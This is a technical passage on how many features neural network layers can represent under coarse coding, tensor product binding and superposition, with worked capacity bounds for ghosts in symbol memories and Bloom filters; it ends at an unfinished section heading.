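# Feature capacity of coarse coding, tensor product binding and near-orthogonal superposition

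## What does it mean for features to fit in a number of dimensions?

The feature capacity of a neural network layer is the number of different things its units' activity can represent. A layer has a fixed number of units, and each unit holds one number at a time. If every unit stands for one thing, such as a letter or a face, the layer can represent exactly as many things as it has units. If each thing is instead represented by a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns, the layer can represent more things than it has units, with drawbacks that depend on how the patterns share units.

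Three ways of sharing units have a worked-out theory. In coarse coding, each unit responds to a broad range of things, and the combination of active units picks out one of them. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart analysed this scheme in the 1980s in *Distributed Representations*. Tensor product binding represents a structure such as a word by multiplying a pattern for each part by a pattern for the place it occupies. Smolensky (1990) defined it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. Superposition gives each thing its own direction in the space of activities and uses more directions than that space has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed small trained networks doing this.

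### Units, vectors and directions

A layer's activity vector is the ordered list of its units' activities. If a layer has two units with activities 2.6 and 1.8, its activity vector is (2.6, 1.8), which is a point in a plane. The activity vector of a layer with d units is a point in a space of d dimensions, one for each unit.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For vectors of length 1, it measures how closely their directions match, from 1 if they are the same, through 0 if they are perpendicular, to −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a two-unit network represents redness along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and roundness along (0.8, −0.6). These directions are perpendicular because their inner product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. An object with redness 3 and roundness 1 produces three times the first direction plus the second, which is (2.6, 1.8). The inner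 product of that vector with the redness direction is 3, and with the roundness direction it is 1. Because the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this method recovers each feature's value exactly, whatever the value of the other.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Requiring only linear independence, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, does not raise this limit, because, as Smolensky points out, n linearly independent patterns need at least n units. With more than d features, some different combinations of feature values must therefore produce the same activity vector. A scheme that stores more features than dimensions has to ensure that the combinations that actually occur produce different vectors.

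### Local and distributed representation

Hinton and colleagues call a representation local if it uses one unit for each entity, and distributed if each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. Smolensky illustrates both with NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input, a window of seven letters, was local. Each position had its own pool of units, one per letter, so a given letter in a given position switched on a single unit. Its output, a speech sound, was distributed over units for properties such as "front", "tensed" and "nasal". The vowel in "we" switched on the units for front, tensed and high frequency and left those for back, stop and nasal off. Many other sounds used the same units.

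A distributed representation does not necessarily hold more features than a local one. In the redness and roundness example, both units respond to both properties, but the two units still represent only two features, and rotating the axes would make the code local. Olah (2023) sets this case aside as trivial in *Distributed Representations*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as the kind of distributed representation in which a layer linearly represents many more features than it has dimensions.

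### Four things that go by the name of feature

A feature is anything that a representation must distinguish, and the three schemes distinguish different things.

Coarse coding began as a way to represent positions in a continuous space, such as the place of a dot on a surface. Continuous positions can't be listed and counted, so Hinton and colleagues count the different activity patterns that appear as the dot moves a standard distance, and call this number the accuracy. A local code with 4,096 units, one per cell, divides the surface into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so a dot crossing it from side to side produces 64 patterns. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 would need a million units.

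The same idea applies to symbols from a list. Each unit stands for a set of symbols, and a particular symbol is the intersection of the sets whose units are on. Capacity here means the number of symbols in the list.

In tensor product binding, each feature is a binding, which pairs a role (a place in a structure) with a filler (the value that occupies it). The string "aba" has three bindings: a in first place, b in second, and a in third. Smolensky notes in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that the size of a purely local code is the number of elements times the number of positions, because it needs a unit for every possible binding. A thousand words that can each appear in a thousand positions make a million features.

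In superposition, a feature is a graded property, such as how strongly a text is about dogs. Each feature has a direction and a strength, and the activity vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

The answer can depend on what we count, even for the same set of objects. Olah discusses an example by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which units represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a local code uses 16 units, one per combination. A code with a unit for each colour and each shape uses eight, and its features are those eight properties. A code that numbers the combinations in binary needs only four units, since four on-off units have 16 patterns. But it can represent only one object at a time, and a later unit that adds up weighted inputs cannot in general pick out "red" or "square" from it. The four-unit code is therefore four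 times as efficient as the local one for single objects, but not for scenes with several objects.

### Sparsity, interference, error and readout

Two counts of features matter besides the number of dimensions d. The dictionary size m is the number of features that could occur, and k is the number active at once. A representation is sparse if k is much smaller than m. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as having far fewer active features than units, far fewer units than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

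Their smallest example puts three colours into two dimensions. Red, green and blue get directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon colour with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands on the same point, so no procedure can tell the two apart. If at most two of the three colours may be present, each point corresponds to only one combination. This sparsity makes room for the third feature, but salmon and white can no longer be represented because they need all three colours.

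Recovering a feature's value from the activity vector is a readout. A linear readout takes one inner product with a fixed vector, as with redness above. In the three-colour code the inner product of any two directions is −1/2, so pure red at full strength gives a red readout of 1 but also green and blue readouts of −1/2, although neither colour is present. The part of one feature's readout that other active features cause is interference. In general, if feature j has strength z_j and direction a_j, and the readout of feature i uses the vector b_i, then

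readout of i = z_i (b_i · a_i) + sum over all j ≠ i of z_j (b_i · a_j),

and the sum is the interference. It grows with the number of active features and with the overlap between directions. (The largest overlap between two different directions is the coherence, μ.)

Better readouts remove some of the error. If feature strengths are never negative, setting negative readouts to zero makes pure red come out exactly right. For a mixture of full red and full green, this corrects blue from −1 to 0 but leaves red and green at 1/2 instead of 1. A sparse recovery procedure considers all features jointly and looks for the mixture of fewest colours that produces the point. It recovers red and green exactly, but it has to solve a small search problem, while the linear readout does one multiplication and addition per unit.

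How much error to permit is a separate choice. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) count a feature as recovered if its readout stays within a margin ε of the true value on every allowed input. When one colour is active with strength at most 1, shrinking the three readout vectors by a third brings every error down to at most 1/3, and no linear readout from two dimensions can do better. So three features fit in two dimensions with a margin of 0.4 but not with 0.3. Garg and colleagues also separate two claims that earlier work often conflated: that the activity vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a linear readout can recover the weights. The three-colour code satisfies the first claim exactly, but the second only with a margin of at least 1/3.

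### Seven meanings of capacity

A statement such as "this layer holds a million features" has no definite meaning unless it specifies what a feature is, how many are active, how much error is acceptable and which readout is used. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the readout alone determines how many features fit. Two independent on-off features share a single dimension, one pushing the activity up and the other pushing it down. A readout that separates positive from negative activity makes mistakes only when both features are on, so it is almost always right if the features are rare. The best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. For rare features and a strict error margin, the dimension therefore holds two features with the first readout and none with the linear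 one.

Shi and colleagues separate seven quantities that the literature discusses under the name of capacity:

| Quantity | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension, m/d | How many candidate directions there are | Nothing further, so it does not show that any feature is recoverable |
| Share of a dimension | How far each direction is free of overlap; the shares add up to at most d | The arrangement of directions |
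| Least possible worst overlap | How close to perpendicular m directions can be | m and d |
| Width for linear readout | Dimensions that one linear map needs to recover every allowed input | k, the error margin and the range of strengths |
| Width for sparse recovery | Dimensions that a joint, nonlinear procedure needs | k, m and a suitable set of directions |
| Distinguishable messages | How many different states the layer can take | The precision of each unit |
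| Computational capacity | How many functions a network can compute with shared units | The family of functions, the depth and the number of parameters |

These quantities can differ greatly for the same layer. A million feature directions in 4,096 dimensions is about 244 features per dimension, but the features' shares of a dimension add up to at most 4,096. Two published capacity figures that seem to contradict each other are often for quantities in different rows.

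### Precision and the counting limit

One of the seven, the number of distinguishable messages, sets an upper limit for every scheme, but only if units have limited precision. Hinton and colleagues warn in a footnote that a unit of arbitrary precision could hold an infinite amount of information. For example, a unit's activity could be a number between 0 and 1 in which each binary digit records whether a particular feature is present. With a million digits, one unit could store any combination of a million features, but neighbouring combinations would differ by 2^−1,000,000, which is too small a difference for any physical or simulated unit to hold. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the limit when precision is limited. If each activity lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ to count as different, then d units have at most (1 + 2R/δ)^d distinguishable states.

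The simplest case is a unit that is either on or off, which is also the case that Hinton and colleagues analyse. One such unit has two states, two units have four, and d units have 2^d. Now let any k features out of m be present. The number of ways to choose them is the binomial coefficient C(m, k). If two different choices produced the same pattern, no readout could tell which of them had occurred, so every choice needs a pattern of its own:

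C(m, k) ≤ 2^d, or equivalently d ≥ log₂ C(m, k).

*Group Testing* (2019), a survey of methods for finding a few infected people by testing pooled blood samples, uses the same argument. Each pooled test has a yes-or-no result and corresponds to an on-off unit, while the infected people correspond to the active features. The survey also bounds C(m, k) between (m/k)^k and (em/k)^k, where e is about 2.718, so the number of units must be at least k log₂(m/k).

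A layer of d = 4,096 on-off units can represent at most k = 313 active features from a list of m = 1,000,000. Choosing 313 features from the list takes about 4,090 bits, or roughly 13 per feature, while choosing 314 takes about 4,101, more than the 4,096 available. Allowing occasional failures barely raises the limit. By the bound in *Group Testing*, the chance of identifying a random set correctly is at most 2^d / C(m, k), which is about 2 percent for 314 features and less than one in 10^22 for 320. Some sets must share a pattern above the limit, but staying below it does not guarantee that a practical readout exists.

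The limit of 313 depends on the assumptions behind it. If each active feature also has one of sixteen strengths, it takes four more bits to specify, and the limit drops to 234. If the units have 256 distinguishable levels instead of two, the layer can hold 32,768 bits, and the limit for features that are only present or absent rises to about 3,400.

A local code in the same layer can represent only 4,096 features, fewer than one in two hundred of those on the list. But all 4,096 can be active together in any combination without interference, and each can be read from a single unit. If every combination is equally likely, the code makes full use of its 2^4,096 patterns. At the opposite extreme, only one feature is ever present at a time, so 20 on-off units are enough for a million features, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Olah describes the two extremes as competing uses of the same exponential number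 of patterns, which can either let features combine freely or represent a longer list of features.

Language models give some idea of realistic sizes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is a network that redescribes activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, with 64 active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers chose both numbers, so neither measures how many features the model has. If 64 of a million features are active, the counting limit is about 980 on-off units, less than a quarter of the 4,096. A local code would need a million units, each on 0.0064 percent of the time. Each would convey about a thousandth of a bit, by Hinton and colleagues' formula for the information in a unit that is rarely on.

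## How finely can broadly tuned units locate a feature?

Coarse coding makes fuller use of units that a local code leaves off most of the time. Hinton and colleagues began their analysis with a dot on a flat surface. A dot has two adjustable properties, its x and y coordinates, so its feature space is two-dimensional. They count six for an edge segment in three-dimensional space. Let p be the number of dimensions of the feature space, while d is still the number of units. Accuracy is again the number of patterns that a moving feature produces.

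### Separate units for x and y

The arrangement that needs the fewest units has one group for the x coordinate and another for the y coordinate. Each unit stands for a narrow interval of one coordinate, so a dot switches on one unit in each group. With 4,096 units, each group has 2,048. A dot crossing the surface from side to side produces 2,048 patterns, and the layer can distinguish 2,048 × 2,048 positions, or about 4.2 million. Accuracy is proportional to d.

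The arrangement fails when there are two dots. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) switch on the same units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁), so the pattern contains all four coordinates but not which x goes with which y. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. With k dots there are k! possible pairings. *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli* (Johnston and Freedman, 2023) analyses the same problem for objects whose properties two brain regions represent separately, such as the sight of a dog in one and its bark in the other. If the two representations have no information in common, all pairings are equally likely, and the chance of an error for k objects is 1 − 1/k!, which is one half for two objects and about 96 percent for four. The two regions can find the right pairing only if they share some information, such as where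 each object is.

Even with a single dot, a later unit can't pick out every possible set of positions. Suppose it should respond to (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not to (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). It adds one weight for the active x unit and one for the active y unit, and responds if the total passes a threshold. The totals for the two wanted positions have the same sum as the totals for the two unwanted ones, because each pair uses all four weights once. If both wanted totals pass the threshold, at least one unwanted total must too, so no choice of weights works.

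### One unit for each zone

Both problems disappear if each unit stands for a combination of x and y, and so for one small zone of the surface. (Tensor product binding extends this idea from single units to patterns.) The units can then represent any number of dots at once, as long as the dots are in different zones. But with d units in p dimensions, accuracy falls to the p-th root of d, because the units have to cover the whole space instead of each axis separately. For example, 4,096 units give 64 steps along each axis of a surface, but only four along each axis in six dimensions, since 4⁶ is 4,096.

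The number of units a local code needs grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems* (1981), Hinton considers parts of objects that vary along seven dimensions of position, orientation and size. A local code that distinguishes 100 values along each dimension needs 10¹⁴ units.

### Overlapping zones

Coarse coding makes the zones larger, so that they overlap and each dot falls in many of them. Suppose the centres of d circular zones, each of radius r, are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1. Each unit is on when the dot is inside its zone. A straight line of length 1 across the square touches the zones whose centres lie within r of it. These centres fall in a strip of length 1 and width 2r, which contains 2dr centres on average. A dot moving along the line enters and leaves each of these zones, switching its unit on and then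 off. The pattern of active units therefore changes about 4dr times, ignoring the edges of the square.

For a given number of units, larger zones give higher accuracy. With d = 4,096 and r = 0.07, the pattern changes about 1,150 times as a dot moves across the space, compared with 64 times for the local code. Each dot falls in about 63 zones. The figure of 1,150 is correct only if every boundary crossing produces a new pattern. Hinton and colleagues note that a dot returns to its old pattern if it enters and leaves a zone without crossing any other boundary, but this seldom happens when many zones cover each point.

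In p dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder of length 1 and radius r. Its cross-section has p − 1 dimensions and a volume proportional to r^(p−1), so

accuracy ∝ d r^(p−1).

Doubling the radius makes no difference to accuracy in one dimension, doubles it in two, and multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32 in six. The factor of 32 is hard to exploit with only 4,096 units. In a six-dimensional space, zones with a radius of a quarter of the space's width give about 42 steps, ten times as many as the local code. Halving that radius would leave most points outside every zone. Doubling the original radius would give 1,350 steps by the formula, but the formula no longer holds when each zone is as wide as the space.

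The 1981 version of the argument starts from two dots a small distance s apart. They produce different patterns only if some zone contains one dot and not the other. The centre of such a zone must lie within r of one dot but not the other, so it falls in one of two thin crescents, each with an area of about 2rs. The expected number of units that distinguish the dots is thus 4drs, which matches the count of crossings. Hinton concludes that the number of units needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/r^(p−1). He adds that the argument is hard to turn into a formal proof because how far r must exceed s depends on the number of dimensions.

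The crescents also show how uneven a random layout is. With 4,096 zones of radius 0.07, an average of about 1.15 units distinguish two dots a thousandth of the width apart, but there is only about a 68 percent chance that at least one unit does.

A regular layout removes this unevenness. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives an example with three overlapping arrays of large square cells. Each large cell covers a three-by-three block of small cells, and the arrays are offset from one another. A dot switches on one large cell in each array, and these three cells have exactly one small cell in common. Each array needs a ninth as many units as there are small cells, so the three together need a third as many.

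Sullins (1985), in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, extends this to D arrays whose cells are D small cells wide, each array shifted one step further along the diagonal. For a grid N cells wide in p dimensions, the number of units is

D × (N/D)^p = N^p / D^(p−1).

The position is read by counting, for each small cell, the active large cells that contain it. Only the true position has a count of D. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million small cells. With D = 250, and a surface that wraps round at its edges, each array has 16 large cells, so the 250 arrays together have 4,000 units. The example layer of 4,096 units can therefore locate one dot among a million positions. Two groups of 1,000 units, one for x and one for y, would do the same with half as many units, so coarse coding is worth the extra units only if more than one dot may be present.

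Hinton attributes the saving to the larger boundaries of broadly tuned units. Each on-off unit has a boundary between the positions that activate it and those that don't, and dividing a space into smaller regions requires more total boundary. The boundary of a zone with radius r in p dimensions grows as r^(p−1), so a few large zones can supply as much boundary as many small ones.

### From accuracy to a number of positions

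The zone boundaries cut the feature space into regions, and all positions within a region produce the same pattern. The layer can therefore distinguish at most as many positions as there are regions. Weisstein's *Plane Division by Circles* gives the maximum number of regions for n circles in a plane as n² − n + 2. One circle makes two regions. The n-th circle crosses each earlier one in at most two points, so it has at most 2(n − 1) crossings. These divide it into as many arcs, and each arc cuts one existing region in two. The total is therefore at most 2 + 2(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = n² − n + 2.

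Ten circles make at most 92 regions, so at most 92 of the 1,024 patterns of ten on-off units can occur. For 4,096 circles the maximum is 16,773,122 regions, but 24 units could distinguish as many positions if they used all their patterns.

Reaching the maximum requires every pair of circles to cross, but small circles that are far apart don't. With 4,096 random circles of radius 0.07, each circle crosses about 252 others. That makes about a million crossing points, and each adds about one region, so this layout also distinguishes about a million positions.

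Weisstein's *Space Division by Spheres* shows that n spheres in p dimensions make at most 2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p)] regions. This maximum equals 2ⁿ when n is no more than p + 1, so three circles in a plane can produce all eight patterns. When n is large, the maximum grows like n^p, which is polynomial in the number of units, not exponential. In six dimensions, 4,096 spheres make at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ regions. This is far more than the 4,096 of a local code, but 64 units could match it if every on/off pattern were used.

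The polynomial limit comes from the shape of the zones. Such *combinatorial* limits disappear if a zone may consist of scattered pieces. *The neural ring* (2012) states that any set of patterns can then arise in a space of any dimension. On a line, for instance, one unit could be on in the right half, another in the second and fourth quarters, another in every other eighth, and so on. The states of twenty such units give the position as a binary number, which distinguishes 2²⁰ positions. In *Neural Coding as a Statistical Testing Problem*, Ost and Reynaud-Bouret (2022) prove the corresponding contrast for model neurons on a circle. If each neuron has one field, n neurons can distinguish positions about 1/n apart. If the fields repeat at regular intervals, like those of the brain's grid cells, the distance can shrink to about 2⁻ⁿ.

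### What broad zones give up

Broad zones give high accuracy (a small movement of one dot changes the pattern) but poor resolution (two dots present together must be far apart to be distinguished). A unit is on whenever any dot is in its zone, so when many dots fall in the same zone, different arrangements produce the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that dots present together should be about one zone diameter apart. Units that count the dots in their zones, instead of being only on or off, can tolerate a few dots that are closer together.

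For zones of radius 0.07 the rule gives a spacing of 0.14, which leaves room for about 50 dots on the surface. The 4,096 units can thus be put to three quite different uses:

| Code for a dot on a surface | Steps from side to side | Positions of a single dot | Dots at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate x and y units | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 1 |
| One unit per zone | 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Overlapping zones, r = 0.07 | about 1,150 | about 1 million | about 50, if well spaced |

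Sullins used simulations to test how many points overlapping arrays can hold. He placed points at random, 50 times for each setting, and kept doubling their number until at least five of the 50 runs failed. On a grid 128 cells wide, with large cells 11 wide, the arrays reached this failure rate at 4 points in two dimensions and 2,048 in eight. With large cells 64 wide, they reached it at 2 points in two dimensions and 8 in eight. Wider cells save more units but fail with fewer points. Extra dimensions help because random points are less likely to be close together in all of them.

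His test was stricter than necessary. It counted a run as a failure if any two points shared a large cell, because his computer lacked the memory to reconstruct the full grid. Two points can share a cell and still produce a pattern that no other pair produces. Even so, the result raises doubts about the 4,000-unit layout for a million positions. Two random dots share a cell in that layout about 21 percent of the time, which is often enough for it to fail by his standard with only two dots.

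Sullins also describes a scheme that keeps the separate x and y groups and adds an array of large square cells to record roughly where each dot is. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the two groups take 2,000 units and a 45 by 45 array takes another 2,025, so the scheme fits in the example layer. By his calculation, it holds up to four times as many points as overlapping arrays with equally wide cells. But he overestimates its capacity because he counts an error only when two dots fall in the same large cell. If the dots fall in the same column of large cells but different rows, both x values belong to that column, and the array doesn't show which goes with which y. Two random dots share a row or column about 4 percent of the time, but share a cell only one time in 2,025.

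Coarse coding also makes it hard for later units to respond very differently to nearby features. These units have to work directly from the broadly tuned ones, because coarse coding is pointless if the network must first convert the pattern back to finely tuned units. If the later units add up weighted inputs, two nearby dots will have similar effects, because they switch on nearly the same units. With the 4,096 random zones, two dots a thousandth of the width apart each switch on about 63 units, and on average only about one unit responds to one dot but not the other. A later unit could respond very differently to the two dots only if that one unit had a very large weight. Hinton and colleagues conclude that coarse coding is useful when the right effect of a feature is roughly the average of the right effects of its neighbours. They argue that this is nearly always true of spatial tasks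 at a fine enough scale, and that the zones can be no larger than the scale at which it stops being true.

Giving similar positions similar patterns also helps when units make mistakes. In *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012) compared codes from overlapping fields with random codes, which gave nearby positions unrelated patterns. Both had the same number of units and patterns and a similar share of active units. The researchers flipped units at random and tried to recover the original pattern. The overlapping fields did much worse than the random codes at recovering it exactly, but they caught up when a small error in position was acceptable.

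Hinton and colleagues add that the zones can't approach the size of the whole space, though crowding usually causes trouble before that. They also say that coarse representations tend to become coarser when they interact, so the network probably has to make units within each representation inhibit one another.

### Units with gradual and noisy responses

The argument from zone boundaries assumes that a unit switches on at a sharp edge and responds without error. A typical neuron fires fastest at a preferred position and more slowly further away, and its spike count varies from one occasion to the next. Its tuning width, σ, is the distance over which its firing rate falls off. Such neurons have no boundaries to count, so the usual measure of precision is Fisher information, J, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the neurons' responses change when the feature moves slightly. The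 mean squared error of any unbiased estimate of the feature's position is at least 1/J.

Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived a general rule for the effect of tuning width, whatever the exact shape of the response and the distribution of spikes:

J ∝ d σ^(p−2).

Narrow tuning is better in one dimension, width makes no difference in two, and broad tuning is better from three dimensions up. Wilke and Eurich (1999) trace the exponent to two opposing effects in *What Does a Neuron Talk About?*. A single active neuron locates the feature to within about σ, so its information is proportional to 1/σ². The number of neurons that the feature activates is proportional to dσ^p. The total information is therefore proportional to the product, dσ^(p−2).

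Fisher information is an inverse squared error, so accuracy in Hinton's sense corresponds to its square root, which is proportional to d^(1/2) σ^((p−2)/2). The two results then predict different effects of doubling the width:

| Dimensions of the feature space | Accuracy with sharp edges, d r^(p−1) | Accuracy from Fisher information, √(d σ^(p−2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | × 0.71 |
| 2 | × 2 | unchanged |
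| 3 | × 4 | × 1.41 |
| 6 | × 32 | × 4 |

The exponents differ because a small movement s affects the two kinds of unit differently. In both cases about dσ^p units are active. If the units have sharp edges, a fraction of about s/σ of them have an edge between the old and new positions. Each of these turns fully on or off, and one such change is enough to detect the movement. The smallest detectable movement therefore satisfies dσ^p × (s/σ) ≈ 1, so 1/s is proportional to dσ^(p−1). If the responses are gradual, every active unit changes its rate by a fraction of about s/σ, and its random variation partly hides the change. The evidence from each unit is proportional to the square of the change, so the condition becomes dσ^p × (s/σ)² ≈ 1, and 1/s is proportional to √(dσ^(p−2)).

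Ost and Reynaud-Bouret analyse model neurons that fire at random times but have sharp-edged fields, with one average rate inside and a lower one outside. These neurons can still distinguish positions about 1/n apart, while the usual Fisher-information calculation gives an error of about 1/√n, so noise alone doesn't account for the difference. Distinguishing two positions takes enough time to observe sufficient spikes, and less time is needed when the positions are further apart. The 1986 result therefore holds better for unreliable units than for units with gradual tuning.

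The Fisher-information rule describes only small errors around the true value, but a noisy population can also make large errors by mistaking the feature for a distant one. In one dimension the rule makes J proportional to d/σ, so J grows as d² if the tuning width σ shrinks as 1/d. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020) finds that this quadratic growth disappears once the calculation includes large errors, and that the best width no longer shrinks as 1/d. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, replace the unlimited feature space with a finite one. Narrow tuning is then better in two dimensions as well as in one, and in three or more dimensions there is a best width instead of a steady gain from broader tuning. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, argue that whether narrow or wide tuning is better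 depends on how the noise in different neurons is correlated, so there is no general answer.

A neuron can also have a different tuning width for each property. Wilke and Eurich find that neurons with independent noise represent one property most precisely when they are tuned narrowly to it and broadly to all the others. Narrow tuning makes each active neuron more informative about that property, and broad tuning to the rest keeps many neurons active. The separate x and y units are the extreme case, since an x unit responds to a narrow interval of x and to every value of y. As a result, these units locate a single dot very precisely but can't show which x goes with which y when there are two dots.

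## How many symbols can overlapping on-off patterns hold?

Symbols such as words have no positions, so each unit in a coarse code for them responds to a set of symbols instead of a zone. The code fails when some symbols together happen to switch on all the units of another symbol.

### Word-set units

Hinton and colleagues applied this to a network that turns a written word into its meaning. Units in the bottom layer detect letters in particular positions, and units in the top layer represent elements of meaning. The middle layer contains word-set units, each of which turns on for any word in its set, such as all words that begin with a certain letter. A word-set unit sends input to every meaning element that occurs in any of its words. A meaning element turns on only if all the active word-set units send it input.

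The elements of the correct meaning always come on. A wrong element also comes on if every active set happens to contain some other word that has it. Let p now be the share of words that have a given meaning element, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of word-set units that each word activates. An active unit withholds its input from a wrong element only if none of the other w − 1 words in its set has that element. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(w−1), so the probability that all u units wrongly send input is

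f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

Each word belongs to u sets and each set contains w words, so there are w/u times as many words as word-set units. For p = 0.01 and u = 100, the formula gives:

| Words per set, w | Words per unit, w/u | Chance f that a given wrong element comes on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 200 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 400 | 4 | 0.16 |

The error rises steeply because larger sets are more likely to include a word that has a given wrong element. A word-set unit sends input to a given wrong element 86 percent of the time with 200 words per set, and 98 percent of the time with 400. At 400 words per set, if there were 1,000 meaning elements, an average word would activate its ten correct elements and about 159 wrong ones. The error also depends strongly on p, the fraction of words that share an element. With u = 5 and w = 5, the error is 0.07 if p is 0.2, but only one in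 ten million if p is 0.01.

Hinton and colleagues note that the formula overstates the error, because it leaves out fine-tuning of the connections and any interaction among the meaning elements. They also trained a network with these two features, but it had only 20 words and 20 word-set units, so it tested robustness rather than capacity. It produced the correct meaning 99.9 percent of the time. With one word-set unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and 83 of those errors were exactly the meaning of another word.

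### Ghosts

The word-set network handles one word at a time. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, analysed memories that hold several symbols at once. Each of m symbols has a pattern, a set of units chosen from the layer's d on-off units. Storing a symbol switches on all the units in its pattern, and a symbol counts as present if all of its units are on. They call a symbol a ghost if it counts as present but was never stored.

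With six units, symbol A could use units 1, 2 and 3, B units 3, 4 and 5, and C units 2, 3 and 4. Storing A and B switches on units 1 to 5, which include all of C's units, so C appears to be stored too, as a ghost. If all 20 possible three-unit patterns were symbols, storing A and B would create eight ghosts.

The active units don't show whether C is a ghost, because storing C now would leave the same units active. Rosenfeld and Touretzky point out that the activity can sometimes rule out ghosts. If every symbol that seems to be present has a unit that no other such symbol uses, all of them were stored.

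They define capacity as the largest number k of stored symbols for which the chance of any ghost appearing stays below a permitted level P. This is a strict standard when the list of symbols is long. For a million symbols and P = 0.01, each unstored symbol can have only about a one-in-100-million chance of becoming a ghost.

### Random receptors

The simplest way to choose patterns is to include each unit in each symbol's pattern with the same probability s, independently of all the others. Rosenfeld and Touretzky call this the random receptors method. After k symbols have gone into memory, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − s)^k. A unit rules out an unstored symbol if it belongs to that symbol's pattern and is off, which has probability s(1 − s)^k. The symbol becomes a ghost only if none of the d units rules it out, so its chance of becoming one is

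[1 − s(1 − s)^k]^d.

With about m unstored symbols, the chance of any ghost is roughly m times this, provided the result is small. Setting it equal to P gives

m = P [1 − s(1 − s)^k]^(−d).

The list is longest when s(1 − s)^k is as large as possible. If s is too small, patterns contain too few units to rule a symbol out, and if it is too large, too few units stay off. The best value is s = 1/(k + 1), which makes s(1 − s)^k about 1/(ek) for large k. The formula then becomes

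m ≈ P e^(d/(ek)) = P e^(0.368 d/k).

For 4,096 units, a million symbols and a 1 percent chance of a ghost, the exact version of the formula gives k = 81.

### Patterns of fixed size and Bloom filters

Rosenfeld and Touretzky also analysed random patterns that all contain the same number of units, L. They found no simple exact formula, so they computed the ghost probability for memories of 70 to 1,000 units and fitted a curve. For P = 0.01 it is

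m ≈ 0.0086 e^(0.468 d/k),

which gives 103 symbols in the running example.

This memory works like a Bloom filter, a data structure that programmers use to check whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter assigns each item a few random positions in a row of bits, sets those bits to 1 when the item is added, and reports an item as present if all its bits are 1. The standard analysis of Bloom filters explains the fitted curve. After k symbols of L units each, the share of units still off is about e^(−kL/d), so an unstored symbol becomes a ghost with probability

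(1 − e^(−kL/d))^L.

This is smallest when kL/d = ln 2, which means that half the units are on. The probability is then 2^(−L), or e^(−(ln 2)² d/k), and therefore

m ≈ P e^(0.480 d/k).

The exponent (ln 2)² is about 0.480, close to the fitted 0.468. In the running example, the formula gives 106 symbols, each with a pattern of about 27 units. An unstored symbol typically has 13 or 14 of its 27 units on, and it becomes a ghost only if all 27 are on.

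Fixed-size patterns do better because random receptors produce some unusually small patterns, which easily become ghosts. Suppose half the units are on and patterns average 27 units. If every pattern has exactly 27, the chance that an unstored symbol is a ghost is 2⁻²⁷, or about 7 in a billion. If sizes vary as they do under random receptors, the chance is about e^(−13.5), or 1.4 in a million. The exponents stay different even in very large memories, because ghosts come from the rare small patterns. Rosenfeld and Touretzky had expected the two methods to become equivalent there, since pattern sizes vary relatively little. *Group Testing* analyses the same readout for pooled blood samples, where a person counts as infected if all of that person's pools test positive, and gives the ratio of the exponents as e(ln 2)², about 1.306. In *Performance of group testing algorithms with near-constant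 tests-per-item* (2016), this 30.6 percent improvement corresponds to 23.4 percent fewer tests.

Bloom filters often have a looser error standard than the one used here. If a 1 percent chance of error is acceptable for each unstored symbol checked, 4,096 units can hold about 427 symbols. But with a million symbols on the list, about 10,000 would wrongly appear to be stored.

The word-set network is also a collection of Bloom filters, one for each meaning element. Each filter's bits are the connections from the word-set units to that element, and its stored items are the words that have the element. The error is therefore smallest when each element receives connections from half the word-set units. For p = 0.01, this happens at about 70 words per set rather than 200. With 70 words per set and 35 units per word, there are still two words for each unit, but the error falls from 5 in 10 million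 to 3 in 100 billion. By the same formula, 4,096 word-set units could handle a million words only if each meaning element belonged to about one word in 10,000.

### Separate slots

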